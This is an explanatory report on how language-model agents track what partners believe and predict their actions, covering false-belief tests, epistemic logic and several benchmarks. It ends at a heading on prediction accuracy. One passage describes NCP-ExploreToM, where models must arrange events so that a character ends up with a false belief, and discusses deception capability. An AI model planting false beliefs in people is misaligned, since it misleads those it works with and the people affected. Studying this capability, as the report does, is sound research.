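# How well language-model agents anticipate what other agents and users will do

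## What it takes to anticipate another agent

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, running in a loop. In each round, it reads a description of its surroundings, chooses an action and sees the result. The model is surrounded by ordinary code, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness writes the prompt, passes the chosen action to a tool such as a web browser, and feeds the outcome back to the model, without a person steering each round.

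Many language-model agents work in environments that others can also change. For example, two coding agents may edit the same files, a household robot may tidy a kitchen while someone is cooking in it, or a customer-service agent may update an account that the customer has open on a phone. The shared state is the set of facts that more than one participant can change. A partner is any other agent or person acting on that state, whether or not they share the agent's goals. An agent anticipates a partner when it forecasts what the partner will do next well enough to choose a suitable action itself.

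Anticipating another agent would be fairly easy if everyone could see everything, but each participant usually sees only part of the shared state, a condition researchers call partial observability. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) studies this condition in a simulated household, where a human and a robot, each with its own language model, do chores such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. Both know the floor plan from the start but have to find the objects. Each keeps a record of where objects are, and in the baseline condition updates it only from its own field of view. If the human carries a plate away while the robot is in another room, the robot's record still places the plate on the dining table, and nothing marks the entry as out of date.

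So the robot can be wrong about the plate. Even when it is right, it can mispredict the human, who acts on a separate record with different gaps. Prediction is harder still because one action in this simulation, such as walking to a table, lasts many time steps, and the two agents rarely choose their next actions at the same moment. A forecast that was good when the robot set off may be out of date by the time it arrives.

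### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied chimpanzees, wrote that an individual has a "theory of mind" if it attributes mental states, such as purposes and beliefs, to itself and to others. They called this a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and because inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour.

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videos of a person in a cage trying to get bananas that hung from the ceiling, lay outside the bars, or lay beyond a box that blocked the way. In the hardest version, heavy cement blocks weighed the box down. A trainer froze the last five seconds of the video, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. She chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and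 all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah was attributing to the actor a desire for the bananas and some knowledge of how to get them. They conceded that this experiment could not establish that. Sarah had solved similar problems herself, so she might have been completing a familiar sequence or choosing what she would have done in the actor's place.

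The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others pointed out another difficulty at the time. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates it with a hungry person searching for chocolate that is in a basket. An observer can expect the person to look in the basket because the chocolate is there, without considering what the person believes. To tell whether the observer is reasoning from the person's belief or from the chocolate's actual location, an experimenter needs someone whose belief is false.

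Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner designed that experiment in 1983. In the version that van Duijn and colleagues give, a boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is out playing, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Children are then asked where Maxi will look when he comes home. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the old location, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had lost track of the original location, according to the study's abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces. When told that the boy wanted to deceive a rival, most of the children who had answered correctly also understood that he would name the other location, unaware that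 the chocolate was really there.

The best-known version today is the Sally-Anne test, a simplification that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith designed in 1985 for autistic children. Sally leaves her chocolate in a basket, Anne moves it to a box, and the child says where Sally will look for it. Most four-year-olds get it right.

A pass or a fail on a test like Maxi's is hard to interpret. Bloom and German note that three-year-olds also fail a similar puzzle about an outdated photograph, which involves no beliefs. Yet even two-year-olds show some grasp of what others know when nobody is quizzing them. Bloom and German describe an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which a toy was put on a high shelf while the child's parent was either present or absent. When the children later asked for help, they named the toy and gestured towards it more often if the parent had been absent. A language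 model's pass is also hard to interpret because stories like Maxi's are common on the internet, along with their answers, so the model may well have been trained on them.

Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. "Sally thinks the chocolate is in the basket" is a first-order belief, and "Anne thinks that Sally thinks so" is second-order. Logicians write such chains with knowledge operators. Premack and Woodruff guessed that about four levels are enough to make a human uncomfortable.

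### Four steps and a missing cup

An agent that works with others has to track what its partner has seen, predict the partner's next action, choose a fitting action of its own, and update all of this when the situation changes. Answering a false-belief question, as in the Sally-Anne test, requires less.

Suppose a robot shares a flat with a woman called Ana. Ana puts a cup on the kitchen table and goes into the pantry for tea. While she is there, the robot sees a guest carry the cup to a shelf in the living room.

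Tracking means recording both that the cup is on the shelf and that Ana last saw it on the table. The second record depends on knowing who was in the room when the guest moved the cup. A robot that stores only the current position of every object can't predict where Ana will be wrong.

With both entries in place, the robot can predict that Ana will go to the table if she still wants the cup. It could make this prediction by asking what it would do in her position. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, recommends this kind of self-simulation for partners about whom there is no evidence yet. But the robot has to use Ana's knowledge in the simulation. If it uses its own, it will wrongly predict that she will go straight to the shelf.

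Now the robot can fetch the cup, tell Ana where it is, or wait. Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on the prediction. Here *p* is the probability that Ana wants the cup, and the measure of each option is the total number of seconds Ana and the robot lose.

- If the robot waits, Ana loses 60 seconds searching if she wants the cup, so the expected cost is 60*p*.
- Telling her costs a 5-second interruption in any case, plus a 15-second walk to the shelf if she wants the cup: 5 + 15*p*.
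- Fetching the cup before she returns costs the robot 12 seconds, wanted or not.

Waiting is best when *p* is below 1/9, telling is best between 1/9 and 7/15, and fetching is best above 7/15. Any of the three can therefore be right for the same cup on the same shelf. A robot that tracks Ana's beliefs perfectly can still choose the wrong action if it misjudges how likely she is to want tea.

The situation may then change because the guest picks the cup up again, Ana comes back early, or she glimpses the shelf through the doorway. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a single-agent version of this problem, in which a kitchen robot about to chop an onion finds that the knife has moved and must first collect it from its new place. With a partner present, the robot must also revise its record of what the partner knows, which its own actions can make out of date. If the robot calls out that the cup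 is on the shelf and then fetches it anyway, Ana will go to an empty shelf with a false belief that the robot caused. Cuzzolin makes continual updating from experience the first principle of a machine theory of mind.

### The same scene as a game

Researchers often describe such situations as partially observable stochastic games, a framework that Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) set out for language models in *Position*. The game has a finite set of agents. At each step the world is in some state *s*, which in the flat includes the positions of the cup, the robot, the guest and Ana. Each agent picks an action, and together these form the joint action. The next state depends on the current state, the joint action and, usually, chance. Each agent *i* then receives a private observation *x*ᵢ and a reward *r*ᵢ, and play continues for a fixed number of steps.

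An agent's history *h*ᵢ is everything it has observed and done so far, along with the rewards it has received. Its policy πᵢ is the rule that turns this history into its next action. Each agent aims to collect as much reward as possible given the other agents' policies. Their rewards may coincide, as when two agents clear a table together, or conflict, as in Rock, Paper, Scissors.

In this notation, the closed pantry door matters because Ana's next action depends on her own history, which contains nothing about the shelf. The robot cannot read her history, so it has to track it by reconstructing the relevant part from its own. Even a perfect reconstruction would leave Ana's policy unknown, because two people with the same information may act differently. In the experiments of Riemer and colleagues, each agent sees what the others did on the previous step, which makes tracking much easier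 but still leaves the others' policies unknown. A good result in that setting is little evidence of how well an agent anticipates partners who act out of view.

### Describing, predicting and acting

Recognising what another agent is already doing is easier than anticipating what it will do next. In one version of the household simulation, when the two agents are in the same room, each gets a line of text about the other, such as "Picking apple_0". If the robot is then asked for its partner's next action and answers "pick", it has only recognised the current one. Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore scored predictions both leniently and strictly, so that a description of the present would not count as a forecast. In the flat, anticipating Ana's next action would mean expecting her to start opening cupboards when she finds the table bare, rather than just noticing that she is walking to it.

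Language models can also predict another agent's move correctly and fail to act on the prediction. Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always played Rock. The models soon predicted Rock reliably when asked, but they still played Rock, Paper and Scissors about equally often. An even mixture is sensible against an unknown opponent because it can't be exploited, but it wins only a third of the rounds against constant Rock, whereas always playing Paper would win every round. The models were open ones from 2023, including Meta's Llama 2 family, so newer systems would need to be tested separately.

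Riemer and colleagues use the result to distinguish two abilities. Literal theory of mind is correctly stating or predicting, when asked, what another agent believes or will do. Functional theory of mind is acting in a way that suits the other agent, and it is measured by regret, the reward an agent misses by not playing the best response. The toddlers in O'Neill's experiment showed functional theory of mind, because they fitted their requests for help to what their parent knew without being asked what that was. People generally act on their predictions, so a psychologist can learn something about a child by asking a question about Sally. A language model may not, so the tester has to check its answer and its action separately.

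Researchers have long disagreed about whether anticipating another agent requires attributing mental states to it. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, describe how a chimpanzee could anticipate a charge without any notion of anger. Having seen pursed lips and bristling hair before, it forms a category of threat display, expects a charge to follow, and adjusts its own behaviour. Riemer and colleagues argue similarly that a machine can predict its partner as accurately as possible without an explicit model of the partner's mind, for instance by relying on a cue that always accompanies the real cause. Cuzzolin argues that a machine theory of mind must also explain why the partner acts as it does, and that the explanation should help most in rare situations where past behaviour is a poor guide, but concedes that how it would do so is still an open question.

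A partner model, meaning whatever an agent represents about its partner, can be a rule about behaviour or a theory about the partner's beliefs. The rule "people look for things where they last saw them" and a theory about Ana's beliefs both predict that she will look for the cup on the table. If the guest texts her that the cup is on the shelf, the rule gives the wrong answer until someone adds a clause about text messages, whereas the theory needs only one new entry in its record of what Ana knows. A correct forecast alone is rarely enough to tell which type of model produced it.

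### Coordinating without foresight

Agents can often coordinate well without predicting each other. Van Duijn and colleagues describe swarm research, in which many simple agents produce cooperative patterns on a scale that no single agent could reason about, as in a well-known algorithm modelled on ant colonies. Language-model agents can also coordinate fairly well by reacting to each other. Szlatincsán and colleagues tested four models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2), and all four wasted less effort when they could see what a partner in the same room was doing. Also making them predict the partner's next action did not reliably help.

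Rules also reduce the need to anticipate others. If everyone in the flat puts cups back where they found them, nobody has to think about Ana's beliefs, and a lock on a file spares two coding agents from guessing which of them will edit it next. Such conventions don't have to be designed. Szlatincsán and colleagues cite work in which populations of language models settled on shared ones through repeated interaction, without explicit negotiation. A team may therefore finish its chores quickly because of good visibility or good habits, so its score is weak evidence that its members can anticipate one another.

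The robot cannot react to Ana while she is in the pantry, because it cannot see her. If the flat also has no rule about cups, the robot has to predict what she will do when she comes back.

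## Tracking who knows what while the shared state changes

A robot helping Ana with her tea has to remember where the cup is and where she last saw it. A guest, Paul, makes this harder because he has his own belief about where the cup is and another about what Ana thinks. After each change to the shared state, the robot has to update its record of the world and, separately, its record of what each person believes.

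### One cup and three participants

Suppose that Paul, like the robot, watched Ana put the cup on the table. Suppose also that after Paul moves the cup to the shelf, the robot texts Ana the cup's new location, and she replies with thanks. Paul doesn't know about the messages.

| Event | Who notices it | Where the cup is | Robot thinks | Paul thinks | Ana thinks | Paul thinks Ana thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
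| Ana puts the cup down | all three | table | table | table | table | table |
| Paul moves the cup | robot, Paul | shelf | shelf | shelf | table | table |
| The robot texts Ana | robot, Ana | shelf | shelf | shelf | shelf | table |

Paul moves the cup, but Ana's belief about where it is doesn't change until the robot texts her. By the last row everyone is right about the cup, but Paul still thinks Ana doesn't know it has moved. If he now hurries to the pantry to tell her, only a robot that keeps track of the last column could have predicted it.

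Filling in such a table is mechanical when it is clear who observes what. ExploreToM, a program that Melanie Sclar and colleagues released in 2024 to generate test stories, does it after every event. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on it with simple rules. People in a room see everything that happens there and nothing that happens elsewhere. Anyone who comes back sees the room as it now is. Containers are opaque, so people know what is in a drawer only if they watched it go in. Under these rules, a program changes the world, copies the change into the record of everyone present, and notes that they saw each other see it. A real flat has no such rules, so the robot has to judge whether Ana could see the shelf through the doorway or has read her messages.

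### Writing the table with K

Logicians write "Ana knows that the cup is on the shelf" as Kₐ(shelf). Nobody can know something false, so Ana's outdated idea needs a different operator, B for belief. With *r* for the robot, *p* for Paul and ¬ for "not", the situation after Paul moves the cup is:

- Kᵣ(shelf) and Kₚ(shelf): the robot and Paul know where the cup is.
- ¬Kₐ(shelf) and Bₐ(table): Ana doesn't know, and believes it is on the table.
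- Kᵣ(Bₐ(table)): the robot knows what she believes.

The text message and Ana's reply replace the entries about her:

- Kₐ(shelf) and Kᵣ(Kₐ(shelf)): Ana knows, and the robot knows that she does.
- Bₚ(Bₐ(table)): Paul believes that Ana still believes the cup is on the table.
- Kᵣ(Bₚ(Bₐ(table))): the robot knows that Paul believes this.

Paul's mistake is a false second-order belief. The last formula has three operators, but the outermost one only describes the robot's own record, so the robot only has to attribute a second-order belief. Some tests count operators and others count the levels of belief that the agent must attribute to others, so their counts for the same task can differ by one.

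The number of possible entries grows quickly. If we leave out pointless chains such as "Ana thinks that Ana thinks", the robot has two first-order beliefs to track about the cup, four second-order beliefs and eight third-order ones. With *n* participants there are (*n* − 1)ᵈ chains of order *d*, so a robot among five participants has 64 at the third order. Most of these beliefs usually match the robot's own view, so it can save a lot of work by storing only the exceptions.

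### Story tests from 2023 to 2026

Researchers first tested language models on belief tracking with short stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, initially concluded that the best models did about as well as nine-year-old children. In the 2024 journal version, each of the 40 tasks combines a false-belief story with three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, plus reversed versions of all four. To solve a task, a model has to get all eight stories right. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, solved 20% of the tasks. Its successor GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do.

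The true-belief stories are there because a model that always names the old location would pass every false-belief story. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 did something similar. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that she believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the probability was still 95%. It was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 97% when a friend had told her the bag contained popcorn and she believed the friend.

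In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself. The story ends by saying that neither man knows what happened while he was away, which may have influenced the answer. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, because a machine that gets 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261 probably hasn't learned to multiply.

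In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) traced many of the errors with transparent containers to the models missing a common-sense inference, that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. These errors belong in the column headed "Who notices it" and occur before any reasoning about beliefs.

Newer models do much better. Ullman's stories are public and may have entered training data, so *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new stories written on the same principles. In its tests, reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, handled the alterations better than other models. The researchers think these models find the right answer more reliably, and doubt that the models reason about minds in a fundamentally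 new way.

A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested whether models mistakenly attribute their own knowledge to a character, as adults sometimes do. GPT-5 assigned almost 100% probability to the place where the character had reason to look, whether or not the model had information about the object's real location. The older GPT-4o assigned that place 43% without this information and about 77% with it.

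These stories are simple. When Sclar and colleagues used ExploreToM to search for stories that are hard for models, accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B, both older models.

Story tests also don't show whether a model would notice unprompted that someone's beliefs matter, however high it scores. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into deciding whether and how deeply to consider other minds, and then working out what those minds contain. A question such as "Where does Ana think Paul thinks the cup is?" settles the first part for the model. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o was nearly perfect at identifying how many levels of belief each question in two existing benchmarks required. Nobody asks the robot in the flat such a question, so it has to notice for itself, while busy with something else, that Ana's view of the cup matters.

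### How a model ties a character to a belief

A correct answer about Sally or Sam could come from a memorised story pattern or from something like the table above. To find out which, researchers have examined the internal workings of models that can be inspected. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, through a stack of layers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

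In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied three models, chiefly Llama-3-70B, using stories in which two characters each fill an opaque container with a drink. They found that the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. If the first drink is beer, the model stores the equivalent of a label at the word "beer" that reads "first character, first container, first drink". When asked about the first character and container, the model finds the label with matching numbers and retrieves "first drink". It then uses that number to retrieve the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each of these two retrievals a lookback.

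They tested this account by transplanting the model's internal activity from a donor story, where the correct answer was "tea", into the original story, where it was "coffee". When they transplanted activity at the final token from beyond layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activity there held the word itself. With activity from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but had the same position in the original story as "tea" had in the donor. So at those layers the activity held the answer's position, and the model had not yet looked up the word.

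If the story also includes a statement that one character can observe the other, the model uses a third lookback to add information about the observed character to what the observer knows. Stories with only two characters are not enough to identify this information exactly.

This is good evidence that the models use a systematic method on these stories, though Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly. Nothing in the stories changes after the characters fill their containers. A character who can't see the other doesn't know what is in the other container, so the right answer is "unknown". Ana, by contrast, has a definite belief that has gone out of date.

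*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) is about outdated beliefs. In one of its stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and the truck's owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. A matching story replaces Alice with a photograph of the truck. The paper also uses short Python programs in which a variable either keeps an old copy of a list or follows the list as it changes.

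In Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, one group of attention heads in the middle-to-late layers detects whether a representation still matches the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. Largely the same heads detect a mismatch whether the task involves beliefs, photographs or code. Across all the model's heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with the pattern for code. Sahin and colleagues also used the mismatch signal from photograph prompts to change answers about beliefs, and it worked slightly better than the signal from belief prompts.

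Bloom and German argued that an outdated photograph poses much the same puzzle for children as a false belief, and this seems to hold for these models too. A general way of handling outdated copies could still serve an agent well if it keeps them separate. But each story in the study has only one relevant belief, one change and two possible locations. Sahin and colleagues didn't test whether the same heads can keep Ana's outdated view separate from Paul's, or revise a belief again when a text message arrives.

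### Making others believe something

Slater and colleagues reversed the story test in June 2026 with NCP-ExploreToM, in which the model has to act so that a character ends up with a specified belief. NCP stands for non-conversational planning, because the model can't persuade characters by talking to them. It can send people in and out of rooms, move objects between rooms and containers, and change an object's properties, such as a laptop's charge.

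One example requires Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is actually in the reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to the reception. Swapping the last two steps fails because Olivia would see the laptop leave.

The 24 basic goals combine six patterns of true and false belief, up to the second order, with four kinds of fact. Slater and colleagues joined up to three of these into larger goals and placed each of the resulting 120 goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, to produce 600 tasks. Of these, 440 involve at least one false belief and 160 involve only true ones. Forty people recruited online did 15 tasks each.

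| | Only true beliefs | At least one false belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% |
| Humans | 89% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | under 1% |

(The true-belief percentages follow from the variances and differences that Slater and colleagues list.)

GPT-5 beat the human participants on the false-belief goals by a wide margin, but the comparison is rough. The models worked in text, while the participants dragged pictures of people and objects between rooms, because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text pilot. The participants had also passed two practice tasks, which removed anyone who couldn't handle the basics. Their success rate varied by about 1 percentage point between settings that differed only in names and scenery, compared with about 5 points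 for GPT-5.

The two Haiku models, the oldest in the test, met almost nine in ten of the true-belief goals and practically none of the others. The true-belief goals are a weak test of tracking because everyone starts in the same room, so a model can often produce true beliefs just by doing everything in front of everyone. To give Olivia a false belief, the model has to control what she misses, which requires keeping a separate record of what she has seen.

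Slater and colleagues take the gap between the columns as a good sign for safety, since it suggests that models are better at informing people than at deceiving them. The table gives only limited support for this. Humans have a gap of 34 points, which suggests that keeping track of what someone has missed is hard, and GPT-5 has a gap of only 8. The tasks also don't measure whether a model would choose to deceive anyone, because the instructions set the goals.

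Slater and colleagues also made a question-and-answer version of every task, in which the model reads a story where the goal comes true and has to answer correctly about every location and belief in it. On the false-belief goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84% of these versions but only 34% of the action versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 81% and 48%. Like the models that predicted Rock and didn't play Paper, these two often failed to act on what they could answer correctly. GPT-5 did about equally well on both, with 77% on the questions and 80% on the actions. In 74 of the 440 tasks it brought about the right beliefs but failed the questions about them, so for this model the questions are not just an easier version of the task.

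### Acting on private knowledge

In NCP-ExploreToM, the other characters act only when the model moves them, so it knows the whole history of the building. *EnactToM*, a benchmark that Juneja, Lu and colleagues published in May 2026, removes that advantage. Its 300 tasks take place in simulated houses with two to four agents, usually three, and a language model controls each agent. Every task bars agents from certain rooms and limits how many messages they can send. In 57% of the tasks, agents can also message only particular partners.

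All the agents read the same general description, such as an instruction to get the house ready for an inspection. Each agent also receives private facts, called secrets, about which cabinet matters, where an object is or which room that agent can't enter. The secrets never include instructions on how to coordinate. In half the tasks, agents also have private goals.

An autonomous coding agent wrote the tasks, beginning each one with a formal goal. In simplified form, a goal might be:

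bowl on table, and K₀(K₁(bowl on table)), and cabinet open.

The middle part requires that agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows where the bowl is. In EnactToM, an agent counts as knowing a fact if it has observed it or received it in a message. This lets ordinary planning software check a goal that contains K. A program converts each piece of knowledge into a true-or-false fact, and adds "observe" actions for agents in the right room and "inform" actions that each use up a message. For the bowl, the planner might find that agent 1 can put it on the table, see it there, and send agent 0 two messages, one about the bowl and one saying that agent 1 knows where it is, while someone else opens the cabinet.

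Language models may not be able to carry out a plan that works on paper, so Juneja and colleagues ran each candidate task with every secret revealed to every agent and rejected it if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information. In the real test, the agents had twice as many turns and messages as in the fully informed run.

Two other language models also screened the tasks and rejected any in which the secrets gave away a strategy. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed this rule and let secrets include instructions, such as to ask a certain partner to open the fridge and pass on the result, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Much of the difficulty is evidently in working out whom to tell and what to tell them.

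A team succeeds if all the physical parts of the goal are true at the end. The parts with K don't count towards success, but become questions that the agents answer afterwards, such as what agent 2 would report about the cabinet. EnactToM measures functional theory of mind by what the team gets done and literal theory of mind by the answers. Seven models attempted each evaluated task three times, on a standard split and a hard one.

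| Model | Standard: tasks | Standard: questions | Hard: tasks | Hard: questions | Hard: questions, right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% | 37.5% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% | 15.0% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% | 17.5% |
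| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% | 5.0% |

The first four columns of figures are averages over single runs. An asterisk marks models with incomplete runs, and Juneja and colleagues counted the missing attempts as failures. On the hard split, no model completed any task in all three runs. Juneja and colleagues compare this 0% with the average of 45.0% on the belief questions, and conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use that information.

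They also read 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to breakdowns in coordinating knowledge. In one, a picture frame had to go on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Only agent 0 knew which cabinet, and it couldn't enter the kitchen. Each agent could send only one message. Agent 0 spent the first turns looking for objects and sent nothing. On turn 5, agent 1 guessed and told agent 2 to use cabinet 40, and agent 2 put the frame there on turn 10. Agent 0 named the right cabinet on turn 16, which was too late.

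In another attempt, an agent that could write only to agent 1 tried twice to message agent 0. Its one successful message to agent 1 was about a chest and did not mention the table number that the team needed. An agent can know who lacks a fact and still fail because it loses track of whom it can message.

### How much the 0% shows

The headline comparison uses two different measures. The 0% counts only hard tasks completed in all three runs, while the 45.0% is an average over single runs. On single runs, the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks and answered 45% of the questions correctly. When success in all three runs is required for both, the figures are 0% and about 16%. The gap is large on both measures, but the models did sometimes complete hard tasks.

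Each split has 150 tasks, but the results also suggest that only 40 were evaluated. The percentages for three-run success all come in steps of 2.5 points, and the published margins of error fit 120 runs per model, or three runs on each of 40 tasks. A model that completes none of 40 tasks three times in a row could still have a true three-run success rate as high as 7%. A model that succeeds in about 5% of single runs would hardly ever succeed three times in a row on the same task by chance, so the 0% adds little information beyond the low average.

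Juneja and colleagues report that the seven models succeeded in 44 of 840 attempts on the hard split. Comparing this total with the number of tasks each model solved at least once shows that a model solved the same task twice in only two cases. The successes were scattered about as they would be by chance. On the standard split, by contrast, Gemini-Flash completed 9 of the 40 tasks all three times.

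The hard tasks were partly selected for difficulty. Current models had failed 90% of the example tasks that the coding agent worked from for the hard split, and 80% of those for the standard split. A new task normally entered the benchmark only if the model used for screening failed it with partial information and passed it with full information. So a success rate of 5% shows that a generator can find many tasks that these models fail, but it is weak evidence of how often they would fail at ordinary household coordination.

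This selection also widens the gap between how well models complete the tasks and how well they answer the questions. Juneja and colleagues picked tasks because teams failed to complete them, without also selecting for wrong answers. But the selection doesn't explain why the average score on the questions rose from 19% on the standard split to 45% on the hard one. The questions in the two splits probably also differ in difficulty.

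On the standard split, the models on average completed 18.7% of the tasks and answered 19.1% of the questions correctly, so the gap nearly disappears. Both Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the questions, while o3 did better on the questions. A team can do better on the tasks because success depends only on the physical result. The frame can end up on the right cabinet even if no agent can say afterwards who knows it is there. The questions also require exact names in an exact order, so some wrong answers may be errors of form.

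The audit of failures needs some care for the same reason. In one published example, an agent opened a fridge and never told its partners. Juneja and colleagues class this as a broken chain of knowledge, but success didn't depend on anyone knowing the fridge was open. In its last message, the same agent said the team still had to find a bottle, which is a likelier reason for the failure. In another example, an agent closed a fridge that the team needed open, because its private goal was to have it closed. Announcing this in advance was poor strategy, but the agent's motive explains the failure at least as well as any mistake about what others knew.

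The agents could carry out the tasks in the check with all secrets revealed, which is the best evidence that private knowledge causes much of their difficulty. The check doesn't show that they would have succeeded three times out of three, so some of the unreliability may come from finding and handling objects.

GPT-5's 80% in NCP-ExploreToM is compatible with these results, since GPT-5 wasn't among the seven models in EnactToM and the tasks differ. A model in NCP-ExploreToM can work out what Olivia knows from a complete record of its own moves, and she always goes where it sends her, whereas each agent in EnactToM has to work out what the others know from a partial view while they act on their own plans. Agent 0 had reason to think that its partners didn't know about cabinet 43, since nobody had told them, but it also had to expect agent 1 to guess in order to see that its message couldn't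 wait.

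## Predicting a partner's next action

A complete forecast of a partner's next action names the type of action, the object, the place and the time. "Ana will pick up the cup from the kitchen table" leaves out the time, which the robot needs to get the cup to her table before she does. Agent 0 also needed some idea of when agent 1 would guess.

A partner's next action is clearly defined when all agents act at the same time steps. In the cooking game Overcooked, two chefs make soup in a shared kitchen, and both act at every step. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) studies agents trained for this game. At each step, the agent predicts how the kitchen will look one step later. The researchers use the partner's predicted position to infer which move the agent expected, which they can then compare with the partner's actual move.

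Household agents don't all choose their actions at the same time. In one setting of the household simulation by Szlatincsán and colleagues, an episode lasted about 2,900 time steps, and each agent chose only eight or nine actions, so after the robot makes a prediction, the human may not choose another action for hundreds of steps. That choice can depend on what the human finds in the meantime, such as a candle in a bedroom that neither had entered when the robot made its prediction.

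### Three switches in a simulated home

The household tasks come from the PARTNR benchmark. In one task, the agents have to put a candle, a candle holder and a plant on the white table in the living room. The robot has nine types of action, such as exploring a room, walking to a piece of furniture, and picking up or placing an object. The simulated human has the same nine and five more, including cleaning and filling things. The average home has about 12 rooms, 56 pieces of furniture and 5 movable objects.

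The same language model plans for both agents, in separate copies that can't send each other messages. Szlatincsán and colleagues ran the household with each of their four models in turn (the two Llama models have 8 and 70 billion parameters, the larger one compressed to save memory). They switched three things on and off independently:

- Sight of the partner: while the two are in the same room, each gets the line of text about the other's current action. It also adds whatever the partner can see at that moment to its own record of objects.
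- Exchange of object knowledge: when the two are in the same room, both records take on the latest known position and state of every object that either agent knows about. Nothing marks which entries came from the partner.
- Explicit prediction: at every planning step, the model writes some reasoning about both agents, then the partner's predicted next action, then its own action.

Three switches give eight settings, which makes 32 runs across four models, each on the same 1,000 tasks. In a further control, the two Llama models were given the position of every object at all times.

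In a published transcript from the candle task, the model predicts during planning that its partner will explore the living room, and chooses the kitchen to avoid duplicating work. On the way, it notices the candle and its holder on a hallway table. At the next planning step, it predicts that the partner, last seen walking in the living room, will explore a bedroom, and it heads for the hallway table.

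### Lenient and strict scoring

Suppose the human is carrying a cup to a table to put it down next to a plate. The human's current action is Navigate[table], and the next will be Place[cup, on, table, next to, plate]. Predicting either action counts as correct under the lenient target, but only the next action counts under the strict target. Here is how four possible predictions by the robot would score.

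| Robot's prediction | Type, lenient | Type, strict | Object, strict | Whole action, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate[table] | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Pick[cup] | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Place[cup, on, table] | right | right | right | wrong |
| Place[cup, on, table, next to, plate] | right | right | right | right |

A robot that can see the human walking can answer Navigate[table] without predicting anything. The lenient target is still useful because actions start and end at different times, so an agent may reasonably be unsure whether its partner has just begun an action or is about to begin it.

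The comparison ignores which cup or table the robot names, since it may not have seen the one its partner is using. Once the partner has declared itself finished, "Done" is the only correct answer under either target. Timing doesn't affect the score under either target, so the robot gets full credit for the last prediction listed in the table whether the human puts the cup down in 10 steps or in 300.

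### How often the predictions were right

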